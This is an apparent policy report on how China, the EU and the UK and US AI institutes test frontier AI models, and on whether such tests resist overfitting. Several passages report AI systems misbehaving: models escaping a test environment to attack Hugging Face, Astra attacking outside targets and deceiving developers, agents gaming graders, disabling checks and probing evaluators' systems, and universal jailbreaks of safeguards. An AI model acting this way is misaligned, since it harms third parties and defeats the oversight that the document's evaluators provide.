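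The state could change this fairly easily on paper, because it already has a procedure for blocking launches. TC260 could add biological weapons or cyberattacks to the list of risks and require 50 questions on each. Those questions would work reasonably well for checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but badly for testing whether an agent deceives its user or can break into a network. For that, officials would need a controlled environment, access to the model and staff who could interpret the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of that expertise. TC260 included agent safety among the priorities it published in April 2026, so Zhou's working group may have to decide how much of it to include in a required test.

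## The EU: legal powers to test and the facilities to use them

Chinese regulators can stop a chatbot from launching, but the test they require leaves out cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. EU rules cover all three for the most powerful models. But they let developers release a model without approval, so the European Commission mostly has to act after release. It needs tests to do that and is still paying contractors to build many of them.

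### How testing enters the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model qualifies if suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. In practice, classification usually depends on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

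Benchmarks matter more below that line. Suppose a company trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model hacks almost as well with a fifth of the computing power. The Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the model's size, its training data and computing power, its types of input and output, and "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". A developer above the line can also use test results to argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which gives it a reason to want low scores on dangerous abilities, even though developers normally want high benchmark scores.

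Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't name any of these tools.

The Commission can then run its own evaluation under Article 92 to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also run one, without that condition, to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to do the work. Its request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.

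Articles 15 and 84 concern AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these qualities. Article 84, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 84 Union AI testing support structures*, requires the Commission to designate at least one body that will support testing and give independent technical advice to the Commission and the national authorities that police products on sale.

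### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies some of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or by other means. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test with scientific rigour and use open-ended tests as well as fixed benchmarks. They must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, and watch for models that hide what they can do. Running the "heron-4471" item once, with a basic prompt and no tools, would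 fall well short of these requirements.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. The second exception could become important because the AI Office is still working out who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications.

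Developers send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one run in ten had a faulty set-up, five samples would include a faulty run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a result matters.

The Code's most important gap is that it leaves the pass mark largely to developers. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though it has to justify the decision. The EU also leaves the tests largely to developers. China's standard has companies write their own tests too, but it sets a pass mark of 90%.

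### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access, and developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

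It has used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

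There is no public sign yet of a compulsory evaluation or a fine. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders asking for evaluations, fines and removals from the market to follow the requests for information. Their letter suggests that none of these had happened by then. But four months is a short time, and Article 92 requires the AI Office to request information before it carries out an evaluation to check compliance.

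In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This incident put more pressure on the Commission than any other. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The incident also exposed a gap in the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how far the AI Office could have acted even with its new powers.

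The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in late July, hardly changed the Commission's power to test models, and the official consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 92. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Gao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For now, companies therefore have less reason to adopt any measurement method the Commission encourages.

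### The contracts for tests

The AI Office is buying much of its testing ability. Its tender for technical help was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four of the tender's six lots match the risks that the Code names. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth is for software, cloud computing and methods for testing agents.

The contractors for the five risk lots have similar jobs. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm might happen and what level of model ability would be worrying, and then build tests for it. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, calls for new tools "that are private to the Commission", which would work as held-out tests. Contractors also fit existing public tests into the same scheme, write a standard procedure for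 reporting results, and run red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies on request.

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, which also includes SecureBio and the risk specialists SaferAI. Their work will take three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work, which runs until the end of 2028. The cyber group became public only in November 2026. It consists of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national measurement laboratory, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

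The money could pay for a few good tests in each lot, but not for a full set of studies each time a leading developer released a model. Split equally, it would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year for three years. If an uplift study had 400 participants and each cost €500 to recruit, train and supervise, the study would cost €200,000, or 40% of a lot's annual budget.

Buying from specialists lets the AI Office start with experienced people. SecureBio already had a contract to build biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), so American and European officials can draw on some of the same expertise. They could also share its blind spots, as the testers who all used one version of Cybench might have.

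So far the contractors have mainly announced plans. Outsiders will not be able to judge what the €9 million bought unless the Commission publishes at least the methods and broad results, as UK AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3.

### Measuring "high impact" at the Joint Research Centre

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so applying it requires measuring how advanced a model is. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is working on this problem. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using existing benchmarks and a statistical method called principal components analysis.

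The method starts with a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks. It puts each benchmark on a common scale, where zero is the average model and one is a standard deviation above it, and then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures most of the variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general ability. With three equally correlated benchmarks, each weight is 1/√3, and a model's ability is:

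(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / √3

A model that is one standard deviation above average on all three would score 3/√3 (about 1.73). The Commission could compare this score with those of the leading models instead of relying only on computing power, which is a poor indicator of what a small model that learned from a larger one can do.

As with CAISI's single ability score, models with very different abilities can get the same number. A model with average scores on the first two benchmarks and a score three standard deviations above average on the third would also get 1.73. If the third benchmark measured knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the two models would pose very different risks. A single number is useful for sorting models into the class, but the AI Office would still need separate tests for each danger.

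The centre has also sponsored *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). Its own researchers are wary of the benchmarks such methods depend on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, such as test questions leaking into training data, poor documentation, and tests that did not measure what they were supposed to.

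### Facilities for products and national authorities

The EU spends much more on testing products than on testing the most powerful models. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities for farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities let companies try out AI and robots in realistic conditions before selling them. The developer of a weeding robot, for instance, can run it on a real farm to find out whether it confuses young crops with weeds in wet weather. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts the budgets at €40 million to €60 million each and over €220 million altogether. The Commission and the member states share the cost.

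| Facility | What it tests | Budget | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office contracts | General-purpose models that may pose systemic risk | €9.08 million | The AI Office |
| Pilot for Union testing support | AI systems already on sale | €1.5 million | National authorities |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Products for particular sectors | Over €220 million | Companies |

The sector facilities could change products considerably, because a company that pays to test a robot on a farm presumably wants to fix what goes wrong. But the companies decide which products to test and what to do with the results. The facilities are also a poor substitute for a laboratory that tests general-purpose models, since a farm lacks the secure computers and staff needed to find out whether a model can attack a power company.

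The testing support that Article 84 requires has started on a much smaller scale. The Commission offered €1.5 million for a single pilot in 2024, according to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024). Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists what the pilot should produce, including a validated set of testing procedures and tools, training material for national authorities and advice on setting up permanent facilities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their central contact point for supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026, Gao reports.

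### COMPL-AI: turning the Act into benchmarks

Without waiting for the Commission, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI broke six principles behind the Act, including safety, privacy and fairness, into technical requirements that a program could measure (Guldimann et al., *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). They chose or adapted public benchmarks for each requirement. For fairness, for example, they measured whether a model's answers changed with a person's race or sex.

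Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 language models. The smaller ones generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models struggled with fairness. Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89 out of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on discriminatory output. Guldimann and colleagues thought the models had these weaknesses probably because developers had concentrated on capabilities at the expense of everything else. This fits the argument that developers neglect what nobody rewards them for measuring, though a test of 12 models can't establish the cause.

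A model can score well on average while failing on one principle, as it can under China's 90% pass mark. The Act sets no numerical pass mark to compare the scores with. Some benchmarks were also narrow. The copyright test checked only whether models had memorised passages from certain books, so it would miss copied photographs or computer code. Many of the requirements came from rules for high-risk systems, which a model on its own does not have to meet.

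A Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step towards translating the Act into technical requirements, but the Commission has not made it an official test of compliance. That seems right, because LatticeFlow sells AI evaluation and would benefit if regulators adopted a framework it helped to build. The project is more useful for showing where measurement is hard than as a compliance test, and developers can still run the benchmarks to look for faults without treating the score as legal advice.

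### Who writes the standards

European standards bodies may eventually have more influence over tests than either the AI Office or COMPL-AI. The Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems, and they gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. If a company follows a standard the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the law. Most companies will probably find this easier than inventing and defending their own method.

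The choice of measure can determine how good a product looks. Suppose a system sorts job applications with 95% accuracy overall, but its accuracy is only 70% for the tenth of applicants with foreign degrees and nearly 98% for everyone else. If the standard requires only overall accuracy, the company can report 95% and leave the gap unfixed. A standard that requires results by group would reveal the gap, even without setting a pass mark.

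Companies have a strong position in this process. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and only 9% from civil society. Membership shares are weak evidence of influence, and a committee without engineers from industry would write impractical standards. But unlike large companies, most charities can't afford to send experts to years of meetings. This imbalance could plausibly affect which measures the standards leave out.

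The Commission has some protection because it can refuse to accept a standard, and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable one. It is less protected against delay. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote the Code, and nonprofits and consultancies are building the Commission's own tests, so the claim that industry-heavy standards bodies write the tests is mostly wrong at present. Developers have more influence than any committee because they design most of the evaluations they report under Article 55. An official European standard for these evaluations could later give developers the same presumption of compliance, and JTC 21's membership would then matter much more.

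### Powers, capacity and the Commission's answer

The AI Office's unit for the most powerful models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan, and Uuk says its AI safety unit had about 40 in the autumn. If ten companies each released two models with systemic risk in a year, checking all of them for the Code's four named risks would take 80 assessments. If all 40 people did nothing else, each assessment would get half a year of one person's work. But they also have to read developers' reports, follow up incidents and manage the contractors.

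The signatories of the November letter to EU leaders want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has also said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Uuk reports that staff and budget limits have hampered enforcement.

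The European Commission argues that applying the Act in stages lets it learn from the first rules before it enforces the later ones. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and that national AI safety organisations should work together more closely. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels help the office find out what to investigate with little effort, which matters because it can't examine everything.

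The European Commission is also considering "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators would have access much like an employee's to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. They might notice a problem before release, which the AI Office would struggle to do from Brussels. The Commission's *Call for participants* of November 2026 announced a workshop for January 2027 to discuss who should assess the evaluators, how long they should stay and when a developer may delay publication of their findings. The AI Office will also have to ensure that evaluators who spend months inside a company remain independent of it.

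The answer is reasonable for the first few months, but it becomes less convincing the longer the AI Office goes without testing a model itself. The Commission could begin with one model and one risk, such as cyberattacks, where its contractors have started work and the AI Office has taken part in international tests. Forty people could easily run a single evaluation. If the Commission published the method and the main findings, developers would learn what evidence it considers good enough.

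## Do government tests change what developers measure and fix?

Even with software, access and legal powers, a government influences a developer only if the developer does something it would not otherwise have done. The table takes a hypothetical government test of whether a model helps users break into computer networks and lists the developer's possible responses from least to most burdensome.

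| What the developer does | Example | Why it may not show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool | Runs its own cyber questions in Inspect | It might have run the same questions in other software |
| Reports the test | Includes the government's result in its model report | Publishing a result costs little, and the company can then ignore it |
| Fixes a fault | Blocks a trick that got the testers past its filter | Its own staff or paid bug hunters might have found the trick |
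| Changes training | Retrains the filter, or the model itself, to resist such attacks | It may have planned the retraining already |
| Delays or alters the release | Launches a month late, or only to approved customers | Its own tests may have given it the same reason |

### What developers would have done anyway

When a company fixes faults that a government tester reported, the tester's influence depends on whether others would have found them anyway. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of the biological safeguards that UK AISI was attacking. Suppose a government tester reports 12 faults, the company fixes them all, and every 1,000 hours of other testing has a 20% chance of finding any given fault. In 5,000 hours, the other testers would have a 67% chance of finding each fault (1 − 0.8⁵), so only about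 four of the 12 fixes would be due to the government. If the chance per 1,000 hours were 2%, about 11 would be. Nobody publishes the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

The crash tests offered a better comparison because the insurers tested only one side of the car. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare, within the same model, the safeguards that governments test with those they don't. But UK AISI concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which developers' own rules also treat as the most serious. Faster improvement in those areas would therefore be hard to attribute to government testing.

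### Faults that government testers found

The clearest cases are from 2025. In July, CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

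CAISI probably deserves much of the credit for this fix. A conventional security tester might have stopped after concluding, as CAISI first did, that nobody could exploit the flaws. Finding the attack took people who understood both software security and AI agents.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also further trained some of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. It then measured its monitoring system against a set of UK AISI's attacks, so the government's work changed both what the company fixed and part of what it measured.

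Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Anthropic's own classifiers. Government testers attacked several versions before and after release, and Anthropic patched weaknesses they found. One attack disguised harmful conversations well enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The restructuring is stronger evidence than a patch that government tests change what developers fix, because a redesign takes more work and should also stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

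The testers' accounts agree with the companies' but add little detail. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements", and the UK AI Security Institute said its testing had benefited from access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Both referred readers to the companies' posts. Outsiders therefore have only one detailed account of each fix, from the company responsible for the fault, which had good reason to show that the problem had been dealt with.

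The special access also affects how much the fixes mattered. OpenAI switched off its account-banning system during the tests and showed UK AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors. Real attackers would have had neither advantage, so some of these faults would have been much harder for them to find. According to OpenAI, by the end of the most intensive period an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have set off many warnings.

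Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, also jointly developed a classifier that Anthropic now runs on conversations with Claude. The classifier was not a response to a test, but it is one of the better examples of a government contributing something the company could not easily have got elsewhere. Few private testers could have supplied the agency's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

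### A fix that UK AISI could not check

UK AISI had less influence over the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses safeguards on many different requests. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including those in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version.

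OpenAI released the model anyway. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that companies have no obligation to listen to government testers. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be sound.

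The objection seems right about this case. UK AISI's finding evidently led to a repair, but OpenAI launched without waiting for UK AISI to check it. A rule requiring a successful retest before launch would have made the company wait. Time is also a problem for voluntary testing in general. In 2024 UK AISI expected its most thorough tests to take several weeks, which is a long time for a company ready to launch.

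### Government results in recent model reports

American developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a new test that UK AISI built after AI models attacked real open-source software projects. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its actions included writing malicious code for other people's projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 attempts.

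OpenAI had run its own test, also on difficult hacking tasks, and recorded no attempts by Astra to attack systems it had no permission to touch. UK AISI therefore added to OpenAI's report an unfavourable result that the company's own test had not produced. UK AISI's result is limited because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it might behave differently outside one. UK AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

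Government results are a small part of the report. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking. Private testers face some of the same limits as governments. Apollo had three days and thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

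The government result had no visible effect on the release. The system card, which OpenAI published on the day it launched Astra, says that an internal report on safeguards informed the safety advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the delays to the company's own safety framework and to the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the government had tested Astra in the usual way and asked for no changes.

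Anthropic has also cited models' capabilities as a reason to restrict them. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in capabilities. It later released the next model in two forms, offering Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners without some of those safeguards. UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, so its results may have been part of the evidence for restricting that model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said METR's tests were consistent with its view that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI research. Anthropic lists UK AISI and CAISI alongside METR as outside testers of its models.

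Google likewise named UK AISI among those given early access when it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, alongside private assessors such as Apollo. UK AISI and Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement the following month. Early access and joint research make it possible for UK AISI to influence Gemini models, but they don't show that a test result changed one.

The Chinese developer Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards. About five weeks after CAISI reported gaps in them, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing its weights so it could strengthen its safety controls. The timing suggests that CAISI's report might have contributed to the delay, but Z.ai said the reason was the new model's hacking skill, and Anthropic still got past the safeguards in most of its tests. China's required filing test has probably changed models more, but mainly in how they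 handle political content.

### When the government suspended a model

The US government had a much larger effect on Fable 5 through export controls, which did not result from a government test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls, imposed on 12 June, followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

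CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That test may have helped officials decide to let the model return, though Anthropic doesn't say how much weight they gave it. The company had a strong reason to retrain the classifier because it could not sell the model in the meantime. This supports the view that consequences change behaviour, but it also shows the risk of imposing them without an agreed test. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models if the law set out a fair and transparent process.

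### The pull of private benchmarks and customers

OpenAI modified two cyber benchmarks for its Astra report. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the published flaws, so it built its own version from 20 newer ones. It also found that the public grading software for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify the cause of a fault, so it improved the grading and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

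These scores contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber abilities "Critical", its highest level, which required stronger protections before release. There is no comparable public case of a government-built test affecting a launch. CAISI uses ExploitBench too. So a common test can influence the leading developers even if no government built it, and officials may sometimes have more influence by adopting a good test than by writing another.

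Customers influence developers' work on everyday abilities even more strongly. On the launch page for Astra, OpenAI advertised that the model completed tasks 1.9 times faster on Mind2Web, a benchmark of computer use. It also quoted the makers of the coding agent Devin, who praised Astra's performance on their internal benchmark. Buyers immediately see the value of faster work, so it is easier to sell than a lower rate of attacks on other people's software in a British simulation. A company worried about legal claims might still care about that rate.

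Safety fixes can also inconvenience customers. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to get in users' way more than it ultimately wanted. Both companies plan to reduce these false alarms. A government tester that looks only for dangerous answers would miss this problem. China at least accounts for it by limiting refusals.

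### Whether better safety scores come from better models

A rising score on a government test might not show that the test influenced the developer, because some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score and found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked it. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

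Suppose that, across earlier models, every 10 extra points of general capability came with 8 extra points on a safety test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 9 on the safety test, only 1 of those 9 points is above the trend. Without further evidence, at most that 1 point can be attributed to special safety work by a government or anyone else.

The results for Astra suggest that newer safety tests differ widely in this respect. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist such attacks, so general ability probably explains only part of the gain. Astra did worse on other measures. OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about how to word its written reasoning, a skill that could help it hide its intentions from a monitor. For reasoning of similar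 length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A government gains more by testing behaviour that doesn't improve by itself, because a later improvement is then better evidence that somebody worked on it. The 12% rate in UK AISI's simulation could serve as a baseline. If a more capable OpenAI model had a much lower rate under the same conditions, and not just because it recognised the test, UK AISI could reasonably claim some of the credit.

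### Influence that leaves no public trace

There is strong public evidence that government testing leads developers to fix faults in their safeguards. The evidence also covers changes in training, but only for the classifiers around a model. There is no documented case in which a government test result led a company to retrain the main model, or to delay or restrict a release. Governments have altered releases through orders and requests, and companies have altered them because of their own evaluations.

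Government tests could influence developers more than public reports show. CAISI shares its results confidentially, so a company might postpone a launch after a bad result and blame ordinary engineering problems. A company might also fix obvious weaknesses before testing, and then no report would mention them. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It did so to make the model safe for general use, but the prospect of government testing could have been one of several reasons. Anthropic also credits CAISI and UK AISI with improving its thinking about what evidence it needs and how to respond to problems. That would affect later models in ways nobody could trace to one test.

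This argument has some force, because companies are unlikely to hold weekly or even daily discussions with testers they intend to ignore. But secrecy can hide failures just as easily. A company that ignores a warning has no reason to announce it, and the companies chose which cases to describe in 2025, so the public record could exaggerate how often developers act on what testers tell them.

UK AISI and CAISI could answer part of this question without helping attackers. Each year they could publish how many serious faults they reported, how many the developers fixed before release, and how many of those fixes the testers checked themselves. A company that disliked its figures could withdraw from a voluntary agreement, so the agencies would probably have to start with combined totals for all developers.

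## Overfitting: can a government test survive being optimised against?

A developer that wants a better score on a government test has easier ways to get one than building a better model. These become more tempting as the test gains influence, because the score matters more.

Official tests are probably more exposed to overfitting than private ones. A regulator that can keep a product off the market has to tell companies what it will test and treat them alike, so it publishes its rules and changes them slowly. People can abandon a private benchmark within months once it stops being informative, but companies have to keep passing an official test for as long as the law requires it. A predictable test and a strong reason to pass it were enough to lead Volkswagen to cheat on emissions. An official test also gives every company in a market the same target, which makes it profitable to study the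 test and sell the findings, as China's filing agencies do.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the 1970s, when British officials were trying to control the money supply. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both this observation and the more familiar version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

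Suppose that, before any test exists, companies whose models refuse more hacking requests also monitor their users more closely. An official could then use how often a model refuses to judge how well its company monitors users. Once companies must pass a refusal test to sell their models, a company can train for refusals without changing its monitoring, and the official can no longer use the score to judge monitoring.

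A test can lose some of its value when developers optimise against it and still be useful. How much it loses depends on what raises the score. A developer can train on leaked questions, test many versions and publish the best score, or train on tasks that closely resemble the test. A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test, even if nobody intended this.

### Training on leaked questions

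An answer such as "heron-4471" can get into a model's training data by accident, because developers collect much of the public web. Researchers look for such leaks by building a new version of a known benchmark and checking whether scores fall.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is an early and reassuring example. It tested models on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure for ImageNet, a famous image-recognition test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers thought that the new photographs were slightly harder and that years of competition on the old ones had caused little overfitting.

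Language models can memorise text, so they are more exposed to overfitting. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that governments used in their first joint exercise, with their scores on more than 1,000 new problems written for the study in the same style. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

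*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that CAISI uses. Models read the description of a software fault and had to name the faulty file without seeing the code. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% on projects from outside the benchmark. In 2026 OpenAI was still concerned enough about memorisation to rebuild ExploitBench from newer flaws.

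### Finding the answer during the test

An agent can also find an answer during the test. NIST reports that CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating, with people checking each success. CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and in "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

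| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for code words and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. Most are too small to affect a ranking, but 4.8% could. Several models found the same loopholes in CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench code word at least once, but none succeeded. This kind of cheating can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model, so clean training data does not prevent it.

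UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of UK AISI's cyber tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. In one test that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. When testers later asked models about such actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

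A model can overfit to a test without its developer intending it. Training rewards the model for whatever passes the grader, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents that learned to pass tests without doing the work.

### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can raise its published score without changing a model at all. Suppose a government test has 500 questions and a model's true accuracy is 70%. The standard error of its score is:

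√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

Suppose the developer tests 27 versions that are all equally good, with independent errors. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 4.1 points too high.

| Versions tested | Average best score, 500 questions | Average best score, 5,000 questions |
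|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| 27 | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |

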